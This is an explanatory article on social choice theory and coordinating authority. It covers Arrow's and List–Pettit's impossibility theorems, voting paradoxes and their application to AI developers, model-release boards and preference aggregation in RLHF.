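# Can many autonomous units be combined into a single coordinating authority?

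## What it takes for many units to act as one

A coordinating authority is a body whose decisions its units treat as settling what they will do on some range of matters. A unit is a separate decision-maker, which can be a person, a company, a state or an AI agent (software that works towards a goal over many steps and acts on its own along the way). It must have its own goals and the power to act on them, and it keeps both after it joins. Parliaments, trade associations and condominium boards are familiar attempts to create such an authority. Economists and political theorists have long asked whether any such body can get many units to act as one without any of them giving up its own will. Much of the literature consists of proofs that some set of reasonable-looking demands cannot be met in full.

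### Authority, agreement, markets and machines

Deferring to a decision is more than taking it into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, with a directive, which is a reason to do something. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a directive also displaces some of the reasons people had before they received it. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an employee to pack the small orders first. The employee may still think that packing the large ones first would be quicker, but at work that opinion no longer decides what he does. If the job is dangerous, he can act on his own judgment again, because the manager's authority never covered dangerous work. Every coordinating authority has limits like this, and some cover only a narrow range of decisions. Philosophers mostly ask whether anyone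 has a right to issue directives, but a coordinating authority exists wherever units in fact defer, whether or not anyone has that right.

An agreement among units does not by itself create an authority over them. *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, Alexander Hamilton's December 1787 essay supporting the draft American constitution, distinguished a league from a government. A league, as he described it, acts under a treaty that fixes its purposes in detail, including quantities, leaves nothing to later discretion and relies on the parties' good faith. A government can make new decisions and punishes those who disobey. Under the Articles of Confederation, the thirteen states' constitution at the time, Congress could demand men and money from the states but could not raise either directly from their citizens. Its demands were legally binding in theory, but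 Hamilton wrote that in practice they were "mere recommendations", which the states followed or ignored as they liked. Congress therefore had very little coordinating authority over taxes and soldiers. Hamilton thought that only penalties would fix this. One can accept his distinction but doubt his remedy, since people also defer to authority out of habit or because they gain by it.

A market also coordinates many units, but nobody in it decides for the rest. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) compares this with coordination inside a firm. In a market, workers move to work that pays more, whereas inside a firm a workman changes departments because somebody orders him to. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate work, and answered that using prices is costly because the parties have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract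 replaces many agreements with one, under which the worker follows directions within certain limits. This is delegation on a small scale, since the worker hands over some decisions and keeps the others. The boundary between orders and prices can shift even within a firm. In Coase's example, a department store can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it.

The owner of a hundred lathes controls them all but has no authority over any of them, because a lathe, unlike the worker Coase describes, has not agreed to anything and cannot resign. AI agents are harder to classify, because an agent owned by a company may still pursue a goal the company never gave it.

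Whether the authority is itself an agent is a further question. List and Pettit ask this about companies, churches and states in *Group agency*, and argue that there are corporate agents over and above the individuals who compose them. A coordinating authority can do its work without being an agent, but it needs views to act on, and to act for its units, it must get those views from them.

### Rankings, utilities and rules

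Three people own the three flats of a small building, and the repair fund will pay for one job this year. The options are a new roof, a new lift, a new boiler and marble for the lobby. Each owner scores each option from 0 to 10.

| Owner | Roof | Lift | Boiler | Marble lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top floor | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle floor | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ground floor | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

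A ranking gives only the order of the options. The top-floor owner, who has water coming in, ranks the roof above the lift, the lift above the boiler and the boiler above the marble. In the standard treatment, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if it compares any two options, and transitive if, for example, an owner who prefers the roof to the lift and the lift to the boiler also prefers the roof to the boiler.

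A utility is a number for how much a unit values an option. Unlike a ranking, utilities show how strongly a unit prefers one option to another, as well as the order. The middle-floor owner barely prefers the lift to the boiler, at 10 against 9, while the top-floor owner wants the roof far more than anything else.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the units' rankings, judgments (their yes-or-no views on some proposition) or utilities into one collective ranking, judgment or utility. Adding up the scores is one such rule, and it selects the boiler, with 20 points against 15 for the lift and 13 for the roof. It assumes that a 10 from the top-floor owner means the same as a 10 from the ground-floor owner. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people are meaningless, but many later theorists disagreed. Majority voting is also an aggregation rule, and so is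 doing whatever the top-floor owner wants. Any function from the units' inputs to a collective output counts, sensible or not, so there are many possible rules. For example, three voters choosing between two options, with no abstentions, can vote in eight ways. If a rule can assign each of the eight a win for either option or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules even in this small case. Theorists therefore write down conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them.

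The Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is one of the mildest conditions. It requires the authority to prefer one option to another whenever every unit does. All three owners rank the marble last, so a board that ranked the marble above the boiler would violate it. The condition doesn't constrain how the board ranks the roof, the lift and the boiler against each other, because the owners disagree about every pair.

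### Four tests

Whether a board can act for these three owners depends on whether its views are coherent and represent the owners, and on whether the owners report honestly what they want. It also depends on whether the board stays accountable and the owners stay in the arrangement once they have handed over power.

Suppose the owners vote on two jobs at a time. The roof beats the lift by two votes to one (top and ground floor), the lift beats the boiler by two to one (top and middle), and the boiler beats the roof by two to one (middle and ground). The board's preferences run in a circle even though each owner's ranking is consistent. If the losing job drops out after each vote, the job that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the winner. The board could avoid the circle by holding a view only where all three owners agree, but then it would have no view on anything except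 the marble. The medieval Church had a milder form of this problem after Pope Alexander III adopted a two-thirds rule for papal elections in 1179. The rule brought stability but also a series of deadlocks, recounted in *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019). In 1270 a crowd besieged the cardinals in the episcopal palace, removed the roof and let in nothing but bread and water.

If the top-floor owner alone decides, there is no circle or deadlock, and the board's views are as orderly as hers. They even satisfy the Pareto condition, since she prefers whatever all three owners prefer. But the board lacks representation, because its views depend on those of one unit rather than all of them. Under pairwise voting every owner counts but the board contradicts itself, so switching between the two rules only exchanges one failure for the other. Arrow's 1951 theorem generalizes this kind of difficulty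 to rankings of three or more options.

Units can be represented without having equal votes. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when some voters have more at stake than others, weighting each vote by the voter's stake maximises total utility in a choice between two options. Three owners could reasonably argue for weighting their votes by floor area, or by who has water coming in.

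Adding up the scores seems to avoid both failures in this building, as long as the owners score truthfully. But suppose the top-floor owner, who values the boiler at 1 and the lift at 4, sees that the boiler is about to win. If she reports 10 for the lift, it wins by 21 points to 20, and she is better off. The ground-floor owner can respond by lowering the lift's score from 1 to 0, which produces a tie and leaves totals that are a poor guide to what the owners want.

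A voting rule is strategy-proof if no unit can gain by misreporting what it wants. A Roman Senate debate that Pliny the Younger described around the year 105 shows how a rule can fail this test. A man had been found dead, and the Senate could acquit his freedmen, banish them or put them to death. Pliny led those who favoured acquittal, who were the largest group but not a majority, and he successfully argued for a three-way vote in which the largest group would win. The leader of those who wanted death then took his followers over to the group favouring banishment, and banishment carried. On McLean's reading, which assumes that the senators saw banishment as the middle course, it would also have beaten either alternative in a head-to-head vote. The two manoeuvres had cancelled each other out by luck, which the rule could not guarantee.

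Even if the owners vote honestly, the result is consistent and everyone's view counts, the board can still give the contract to the chair's brother-in-law at twice the going rate. No aggregation rule prevents this, so a board can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. James Madison, the main author of the plan from which the American constitution grew, wrote that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". To do the same with its board, a condominium needs measures such as audits, annual elections and a way to remove the chair.

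Members can also stop supporting the common authority. Hamilton thought that in any union of lesser sovereignties each member tends to "fly off from the common centre", because those who hold power dislike outside control. He also described how noncompliance spread among the states. At first they complied with Congress's demands to unequal degrees. The states that complied least gave the others an excuse and a temptation to do the same, and each state asked why it should carry more than its share. One after another they withdrew their support, and the common authority weakened without any state formally leaving.

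Formally leaving a group can be easy or very difficult. A company can usually leave a trade association by sending a letter, and is most likely to do so just after the association makes a decision that would cost it money. A condominium owner who wants to escape the board's authority has to sell the flat, and the buyer takes on the same obligations. The condominium's stable membership is therefore weak evidence that the owners accept the board. David Hume made a similar argument against inferring consent from people's continued residence in a country. He imagined a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into a stormy sea. The man does not consent merely by staying on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the argument inconclusive, since soldiers who surrender to avoid being killed do seem bound by their promise.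 The argument still gives a reason to consider how hard it is to leave before drawing conclusions from the number who stay.

### Where the question comes from

The mathematical side goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 essay on majority decisions contains one result that supports majority voting and one that shows a problem with it. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one juror, and the advantage grows with the size of the jury. With three options, however, majorities can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as in the building with the leaking roof. In the same decade, Americans were arguing over how thirteen states could hand power to a common government and keep it in check. Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, met Condorcet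 regularly, and Madison sent a copy of the 1785 essay to a fellow Virginian, Edmund Randolph. But Madison was sceptical of Condorcet's constitutional ideas. *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions* (McLean, 2009) records that in December 1788 Madison explained why he had not translated Condorcet's *New Haven Letters*. He partly lacked time, and partly thought that a single legislature of the kind Condorcet favoured in them would be a deadly blow to republicanism. Later generations largely forgot the mathematics until the economist Duncan Black recovered it in the mid-twentieth century, and in 1951 Arrow extended the inquiry from particular voting methods to all possible ones. The study of polycentric government, in which several centres of authority decide independently within common rules, dates from a 1961 paper by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren.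 In the 2020s researchers applied both lines of work to populations of AI agents and to the companies that develop AI, some of which are now planning a common standards body.

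## Combining rankings

Nine hypothetical AI developers are trying to agree on how fast to build more powerful systems. They can choose no common limit on the pace (N), a voluntary limit (V) or a legal limit (L). They form three blocs of three. Bloc 1 wants no limit, but prefers a voluntary limit to a legal one. Bloc 2 wants restraint but distrusts legislators, so it ranks a voluntary limit first, a legal limit second and no limit last. Bloc 3 wants a legal limit, but prefers no limit to a voluntary one because it fears that a voluntary limit would bind only the companies willing to follow it.

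| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | V | L |
| 2 | V | L | N |
| 3 | L | N | V |

N beats V with the votes of blocs 1 and 3, V beats L with those of blocs 1 and 2, and L beats N with those of blocs 2 and 3. Each majority is six companies to three, and the majorities form a cycle, like the votes on the roof, the lift and the boiler, even though nobody has made a mistake or voted dishonestly. Although each bloc has a best option, the nine companies together have none, because whichever option they pick, six of them prefer another.

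Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options without ties in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of these, about 6 per cent, produce a cycle. The share grows with the number of voters and options, so large electorates would often see cycles if every combination of rankings were equally likely. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. The nine developers' interests, however, have put them in one of the 12 cases that produce a cycle.

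### Arrow's theorem

Arrow set conditions for an aggregation rule f, which turns the list of the units' rankings into a ranking for the authority, and asked which rules could meet them all. In his notation, x Rᵢ y means that unit i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that it strictly prefers x. R and P without an index describe the authority's ranking in the same way. The table gives his five conditions as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

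| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule can handle any rankings the units might have | f has a value for every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ |
| Ordering | The authority's ranking is complete and transitive | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Pareto | If every unit prefers one option to another, so does the authority | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
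| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the authority ranks two options depends only on how the units rank those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then R and R* agree on x and y |
| No dictator | No unit gets its way on every pair, whatever the others want | There is no unit j such that x Pⱼ y implies x P y for every list and all x and y |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of units, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering.

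The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that the ordering condition takes a property of rational individuals and demands it of a group, which is a different sort of thing. Arrow answered that a group with an ordering reaches the same choice whatever path it takes. With a cycle, as in the building, whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. The independence condition means that when the authority compares N with V, it may consider only how the blocs rank N against V, not where they put L.

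The standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any two options, the authority prefers one to the other whenever all the group's members do, whatever the outsiders want. By the Pareto condition, the group of all units is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

The proof begins with a lemma: a group that gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else is opposed gets its way on every pair. Suppose group G wins on x over y although every outsider prefers y to x. Let G's members rank x first, y second and a third option z last, and let the outsiders put y above both x and z. The authority prefers x to y because G wins on that pair, and y to z because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. The outsiders could have ranked x and z in either order, and by independence the position of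 y cannot affect this comparison, so G wins on x over z whatever the outsiders prefer. If G's members instead rank z, x, y and the outsiders put x last, the same reasoning shows that G wins on z over y. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair.

Now suppose that blocs 1 and 2 together are decisive, and give the three blocs the rankings they had at the start. Blocs 1 and 2 both put V above L, so the authority does too. If it also puts N above L, it sides with bloc 1 against everyone else, because only bloc 1 prefers N to L. If it does not, then N ranks no higher than L and therefore below V, so the authority sides with bloc 2 alone, the only bloc that prefers V to N. Either way, a single bloc has won on one pair against all the others, so by the lemma it is decisive on every pair. The same argument splits that bloc of three companies, and then whichever part is decisive,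 until one decisive company is left, which is a dictator.

Arrow's proof relies on Condorcet's cycle. The unrestricted domain condition lets us assign the units the rankings that produce the cycle, and the ordering condition requires that the authority's own ranking contain no cycle.

Dropping any one of the conditions makes it possible to combine the rankings, but dropping the ban on dictators or the Pareto condition gives unattractive results. If dictators are allowed, one company decides for nine. Without the Pareto condition, the possible rules include a ranking fixed in advance and one that always reverses a chosen unit's ranking.

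### Preferences along a single line

Suppose bloc 3 changes its ranking to L, V, N, perhaps because it has come to trust its competitors to keep a voluntary limit. V now beats N with the votes of blocs 2 and 3 and beats L with those of blocs 1 and 2, while L still beats N. The majorities therefore produce the ranking V, L, N, without a cycle.

The difference is that these preferences are single-peaked. One can line up the options, here from loosest to strictest, so that each bloc likes an option less the further it lies from the bloc's favourite on either side. This means that if y lies between x and z on the line, no bloc ranks y below both. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting always yields an ordering, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Here the median voter is bloc 2. With an even number of voters,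 ties can still break transitivity. The economist Hervé Moulin addressed this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking along the same line.

No other line-up fits the original rankings either, which Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, leaves as an exercise to check. This is because the option in the middle can't be anyone's last choice, but L is last for bloc 1, N for bloc 2 and V for bloc 3. Amartya Sen found a weaker requirement that also prevents cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The original rankings fail this too, since each option is ranked first, second and last once each.

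Bloc 3 could reasonably put V last because it judged the options both by how much restraint they bring and by how evenly the burden falls. Suppose it scores restraint as 0 for N, 1 for V and 2 for L, and subtracts 2 points for a limit that leaves some competitors free. N then scores 0, V scores −1 and L scores 2. On restraint alone, bloc 3 would rank L, V, N. The penalty for unevenness moves V to last place and brings back the cycle.

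If proposals can vary freely in two respects, the difficulty is worse than one awkward ranking. For example, if the three blocs bargain over how strict the limit is and how many companies it covers, each proposal is a point on a plane. Each bloc prefers proposals closer to its ideal point, and the three ideal points form a triangle. Every proposal lies off the line through some pair of ideal points. Moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so those two blocs vote for the change, and the original proposal loses. Since this is true of any proposal, each one loses to some other.

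Knowing what the members want doesn't always help either. Arrow gave the case of people who care only about their own consumption, for whom a rule needn't cover every conceivable ranking. But majority voting can still go in a circle when three such blocs divide a quota of computing power. A split of 60, 40 and 0 loses to 0, 60 and 40, since the second and third blocs both gain. That split loses to 40, 0 and 60, which in turn loses to the first. An authority that divides something among its members will meet this problem more often than one that sets a single level for everyone.

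Some political theorists hope that discussion will lead members to place the options along a single line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that results from deliberative polls, which record people's preferences before and after a period of group discussion, are consistent with this hope, though it calls for more evidence. Discussion might do less for bloc 3 than a guarantee that every competitor will join the voluntary limit, because bloc 3's ranking is based on a fear about what others will do. Discussion could as easily spread that fear to bloc 2.

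### Higher quotas and incomplete rankings

A body can also require more than a bare majority, so that one option beats another only if at least q of the n members prefer it. With k options, no cycle can arise if q is greater than n(k − 1)/k. A cycle through all k options needs k winning groups, one for each link, and each group leaves out at most n − q members. When q is above the threshold, k(n − q) is less than n, so at least one member belongs to every group. That member would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the next, which a transitive ranking rules out. Shorter cycles need fewer groups and fail for the same reason.

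The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura generalised this in 1979. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common, and the rule cannot produce cycles if there are fewer options than that. For simple majorities the number is three, so cycles become possible with a third option. The exception is four voters, where the number is four. With nine members and a quota of seven, each winning group leaves out at most two members, so four groups leave out at most eight and must share at least one. Five groups can leave out all nine, so the number is five and the rule can handle up to four options without cycles.

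| Number of options | Smallest safe quota among nine members |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 7 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 |
| 9 or more | 9 |

A quota of seven ends the developers' cycle but produces deadlock. Any three companies can block a proposal, and each bloc has three. No option in the cycle gets more than six votes against another, so none beats any other. Meanwhile the companies go on building without a limit, which is what bloc 1 wanted. A high quota helps whoever prefers the default. That can be deliberate, as when a jury needs a large majority to convict because the law presumes innocence. The developers could instead require seven votes before anyone starts a large training run, so that a stalemate would mean restraint. But they would first have to agree on the default, and the blocs are just as divided on that question.

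A quota rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up a complete, transitive ranking. The strictest quota is unanimity, which left the condominium board with a view only on the marble and would leave the developers with none. Treating each disputed pair as a tie would fill the gaps, but the ties would not be transitive, because the authority could be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, and still prefer x to z.

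Perhaps that is tolerable. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a choice can be independent of the path taken to it even if ties are not transitive, provided that strict preferences are. Sen had already found a rule that satisfies this weaker demand together with Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group of units whose shared preferences always prevail and whose members can each veto any collective preference that goes against their own. If all nine companies belong to it, the body will rarely decide anything. If only three belong, the body will decide more, but the other six companies will have no say whenever the three agree.

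### More information about the units

Independence excludes much of the information in the rankings from the decision, and the Borda count uses some of it. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, defended this rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The rule always produces an ordering, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. With one ballot per bloc, N, V and L get three points each. This tie is at least coherent, and the developers could break it by drawing lots.

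The weakness appears when a fourth option is added. Let D be a legal limit that takes effect only in ten years. If every bloc ranks D last, the other three still tie, now at six points each. If every bloc instead ranks D immediately below L, L wins with six points, against five for V, four for N and three for D, even though no bloc has changed how it ranks N, V and L against one another. Anyone who wants L therefore has a reason to propose a weaker version of it. The rule also gives individual voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with fifteen voters and four options, z beats x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who already prefers x to z moves x to the top of the ballot and z to the bottom, x wins by 52 to 51.

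Scholars disagree about whether this is a defect in Borda's rule or in the condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that Arrow's word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it is odd to forbid any use of what voters thought of him. Iain McLean defended independence because rules without it are grossly open to manipulation. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining human preferences, describes a compromise condition that the Borda count does satisfy, under which a rule comparing two options may also consider how many others each voter ranks between them. This treats distance in the ranking as a sign of how much a voter cares. The sign is unreliable, because adding D, a near-copy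 of L, widens the gap between L and N without anybody caring more.

Utilities measure strength of preference directly. The figures below fit the blocs' original rankings.

| | N | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Bloc 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Bloc 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up the scores selects V. Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off bloc, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, selects L. Both rules satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's five conditions for utilities, but only if the blocs' scores can be compared with each other. Sen showed that if they can't be, the impossibility still holds, however precise the scores are. Doubling bloc 3's scores, for example, changes the totals to 18, 21 and 28, so L overtakes V, and bloc 3's own choices cannot show whether the doubled scores are the right ones.

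Combining the blocs' scores requires deciding how much a point from one bloc is worth relative to a point from another. How hard that is depends on what the scores measure. Companies can compare lost revenue in dollars, but lost revenue is a poor measure of how much a company that fears a catastrophe values a slower pace. Grades are also hard to compare. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option and that the median grade should count. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this method, but the method makes sense only if an A from bloc 1 means the same as an A from bloc 3.

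### Training AI on many people's preferences

AI companies already combine rankings when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Those people disagree with one another. Mishra (2023) concluded from this, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI systems democratically, and that universal alignment by RLHF, meaning alignment with the values of every user, is impossible.

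Only the claim about voting rules comes from Arrow. Mishra illustrates it with three possible answers and three groups of annotators, of 30, 45 and 25 per cent, whose rankings form the same cycle as the developers'. Counting first choices selects the second answer, with 45 per cent. Eliminating the least popular answer and transferring its votes selects the first, with 55 per cent. The paper attaches these results to the wrong rules, but the two rules do select different answers. Two companies could therefore hire annotators with identical views and still end up with different models, so Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rule along with the model. This is sensible advice. It assumes that usable rules exist, and Arrow's theorem does leave many, though each has a known fault.

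Mishra's claim that universal alignment is impossible rests on Sen's liberal paradox, by which no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and a private sphere for each of two people. Mishra concludes that a model trained in this way will always violate somebody's private preferences. But the theorem shows only that every rule fails for some combination of preferences, which real users may or may not have. In Mishra's own example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party. He lets one annotator's preferences settle both of the pairs he considers, which produces a consistent ranking. A conflict arises only if the other annotator decides the remaining pair.

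If two users want opposite answers to the same question, a model that gives everyone the same answer must disappoint one of them. No theorem is needed to show this, and Mishra's recommendation of models for narrower groups of users would solve part of the problem.

Later researchers have mostly used the theorems to guide design. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes using social choice theory to decide who should give feedback, what kind they should give and how to combine it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers work identifying when particular training methods provably violate desirable conditions, and warns that the classical theory alone misses distinctive features of alignment.

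Some of this work shows that companies may be using rules they never chose. Direct preference optimization trains a model directly on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. According to Stanford's chapter, under ideal assumptions it raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its Borda score, here the rate at which it wins against other answers the model might give. This fails if annotators see some kinds of answer more often than others, or if different annotators judge different pairs. A company that trains this way is therefore roughly using Borda's rule rather than Condorcet's, so an answer's standing depends on which other answers are in the pool.

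Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, depart furthest from the all-or-nothing reading. They describe an AI system as a function that takes a user's request and the stated preferences of various stakeholders and returns an output. Such systems are too complex and too random for anyone to guarantee that they always meet a condition, so the paper proposes counting how often they break it. For the Pareto condition, testers would compare an output that takes account of the stakeholders' preferences with one that ignores them, and record a failure whenever every stakeholder prefers the one that ignores them. The proposal is still untested, and the counts would depend heavily on which requests the testers chose. But the counts would distinguish a system that fails once in ten thousand requests from one that fails often, which Arrow's theorem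 does not do. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that many current systems take no stakeholder preferences as input at all, which is a more basic failure of representation than any that Arrow described.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must turn every possible list of rankings into a complete ranking, using the rankings alone. It does not show that no acceptable authority exists, or that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, as the political scientist William Riker took it to show. A standards body may have a fair idea of what its members want, and may need one decision this year, not a ranking of everything it might ever do. Arrow called his conditions value judgments and recognised that satisfying them all is sometimes undesirable. He later remarked that most systems don't work badly all the time.

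The conditions are also an imperfect test of whether a rule is acceptable. Mishra notes that if two people hold all the power between them, there is formally no dictator. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how a harmless arrangement can have one. Zelig, who has no opinions of his own, sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Two votes out of three make a majority, so the committee always prefers what Zelig prefers, and he counts as a dictator although he only follows. The example depends on his habit ruling out many combinations of preferences, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

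The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters and both options alike, and responds to changes of mind in the right direction. But somebody has to reduce a longer list to two. Suppose the developers first vote on which kind of limit to have, and then on whether to have it at all. V beats L, then N beats V, so there is no limit, although six of the nine companies prefer a legal limit to none. If they agreed on that order beforehand and all nine abide by the result, they still have a coordinating authority, though Blocs 2 and 3 might well ask for a different order next time.

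## Combining judgments

Majority rule works well with two options, and many questions of fact can be answered only yes or no. But problems return when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others.

Suppose three evaluators, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must decide whether a company should delay the release of an AI model. They have agreed to call for a delay if and only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are insufficient. Ada thinks both are true. Ben agrees that the model has a dangerous capability but thinks the safeguards are sufficient. Cleo thinks the safeguards are insufficient but doesn't think the model has a dangerous capability.

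| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards insufficient? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three have applied the agreed rule correctly. Yet if the board adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are insufficient and that the release should go ahead, which the rule forbids. This happens because a majority accepts each premise, but only Ada accepts both.

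Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts. In a 1993 example by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. The judges split just as the evaluators do. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee or a political party.

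### The List–Pettit theorem

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. The proof leaves out degrees of confidence. It assumes at least two units and a list of propositions that includes two simple ones, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Here P is "the model has a dangerous capability", Q is "its safeguards are insufficient", and under the agreed rule "P and Q" amounts to "the release should be delayed".

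| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule can handle any combination of judgments, as long as each unit's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Anonymity | If the units swap judgments with one another, the result stays the same |
| Systematicity | The collective answer on a proposition depends only on the units' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition |
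| Completeness | The authority accepts each proposition or its negation |
| Consistency | It never accepts both |
| Deductive closure | It accepts every listed proposition that follows from those it accepts |

No aggregation rule meets all six conditions. Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat propositions with the same number of yes votes alike. On the evaluators' board, P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two yes votes, the last from Ben and Cleo, so the board must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to reject P, reject Q and accept "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

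The proof extends to any larger odd number of evaluators if the extra evaluators are added in pairs, one who agrees with Ada and one who denies both premises. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three propositions, so the counts stay equal. With an even number, half the evaluators could affirm "P and Q" and half could deny it, and the rule would have to accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither. Requiring two-thirds or unanimity doesn't help, because those rules also depend only on the count.

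On a second board, two members affirm both premises but oppose a delay, and the third denies both premises but wants one. All three have broken the agreed rule, yet the vote on each question is the same as on Ada's board. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a companion paper with the same main title, uses a similar comparison to explain the theorem. A rule that uses only the counts cannot distinguish consistent members from inconsistent ones, so it is unsurprising that it cannot guarantee a consistent result. The mathematician Donald Saari had made the same observation about rankings and concluded that theorists should drop Arrow's independence condition. List and Pettit leave open whether to draw that conclusion.

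List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's, but neither follows from the other. One can restate the nine developers' cycle as a discursive dilemma. Six developers accept "no limit is better than a voluntary one" and six accept "a voluntary limit is better than a legal one", but only three accept "no limit is better than a legal one", although all nine agree that it follows from the other two. List and Pettit's conditions are stronger than Arrow's in two ways. Anonymity requires more than the absence of a dictator, and systematicity requires both independence and the same standard for every proposition. But their theorem doesn't need the Pareto condition.

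Translating judgments into rankings is harder. Ada's judgments show which set of answers she thinks is correct, but not whether she would rather the board adopt Ben's answers or Cleo's. If Ada and Ben both rank Cleo's answers second, then Ben and Cleo form a majority that prefers Cleo's answers to Ada's, and Ada and Cleo form a majority that prefers them to Ben's. The majority preferences among the sets of answers then don't form a cycle, although the votes on the separate questions still contradict one another.

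### What the board can do

Boards do reach decisions, but they must give up one of the conditions to do so coherently. The table shows the results of different procedures applied to the same three opinions when everyone votes honestly.

| Procedure | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards insufficient? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | No view | No view | No |
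| Vote on capability, then delay, then safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on safeguards, then delay, then capability | No | Yes | No |
| Accept only what is unanimous | No view | No view | No view |

Under a premise-based procedure, the board votes on the capability and the safeguards and derives the decision from the results. This abandons systematicity, because the board no longer votes on the delay itself. The company gets a reason along with the decision, and knows that it should improve its safeguards. But the procedure can produce a decision that every member opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so all three oppose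 the purchase. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so they buy the guard.

People can also disagree about which claims are premises. An evaluator who has watched the model in careful trials for months may be more confident that it is safe to release than that any separate claim about its safeguards is true, and may judge those claims by reasoning backwards from that conclusion.

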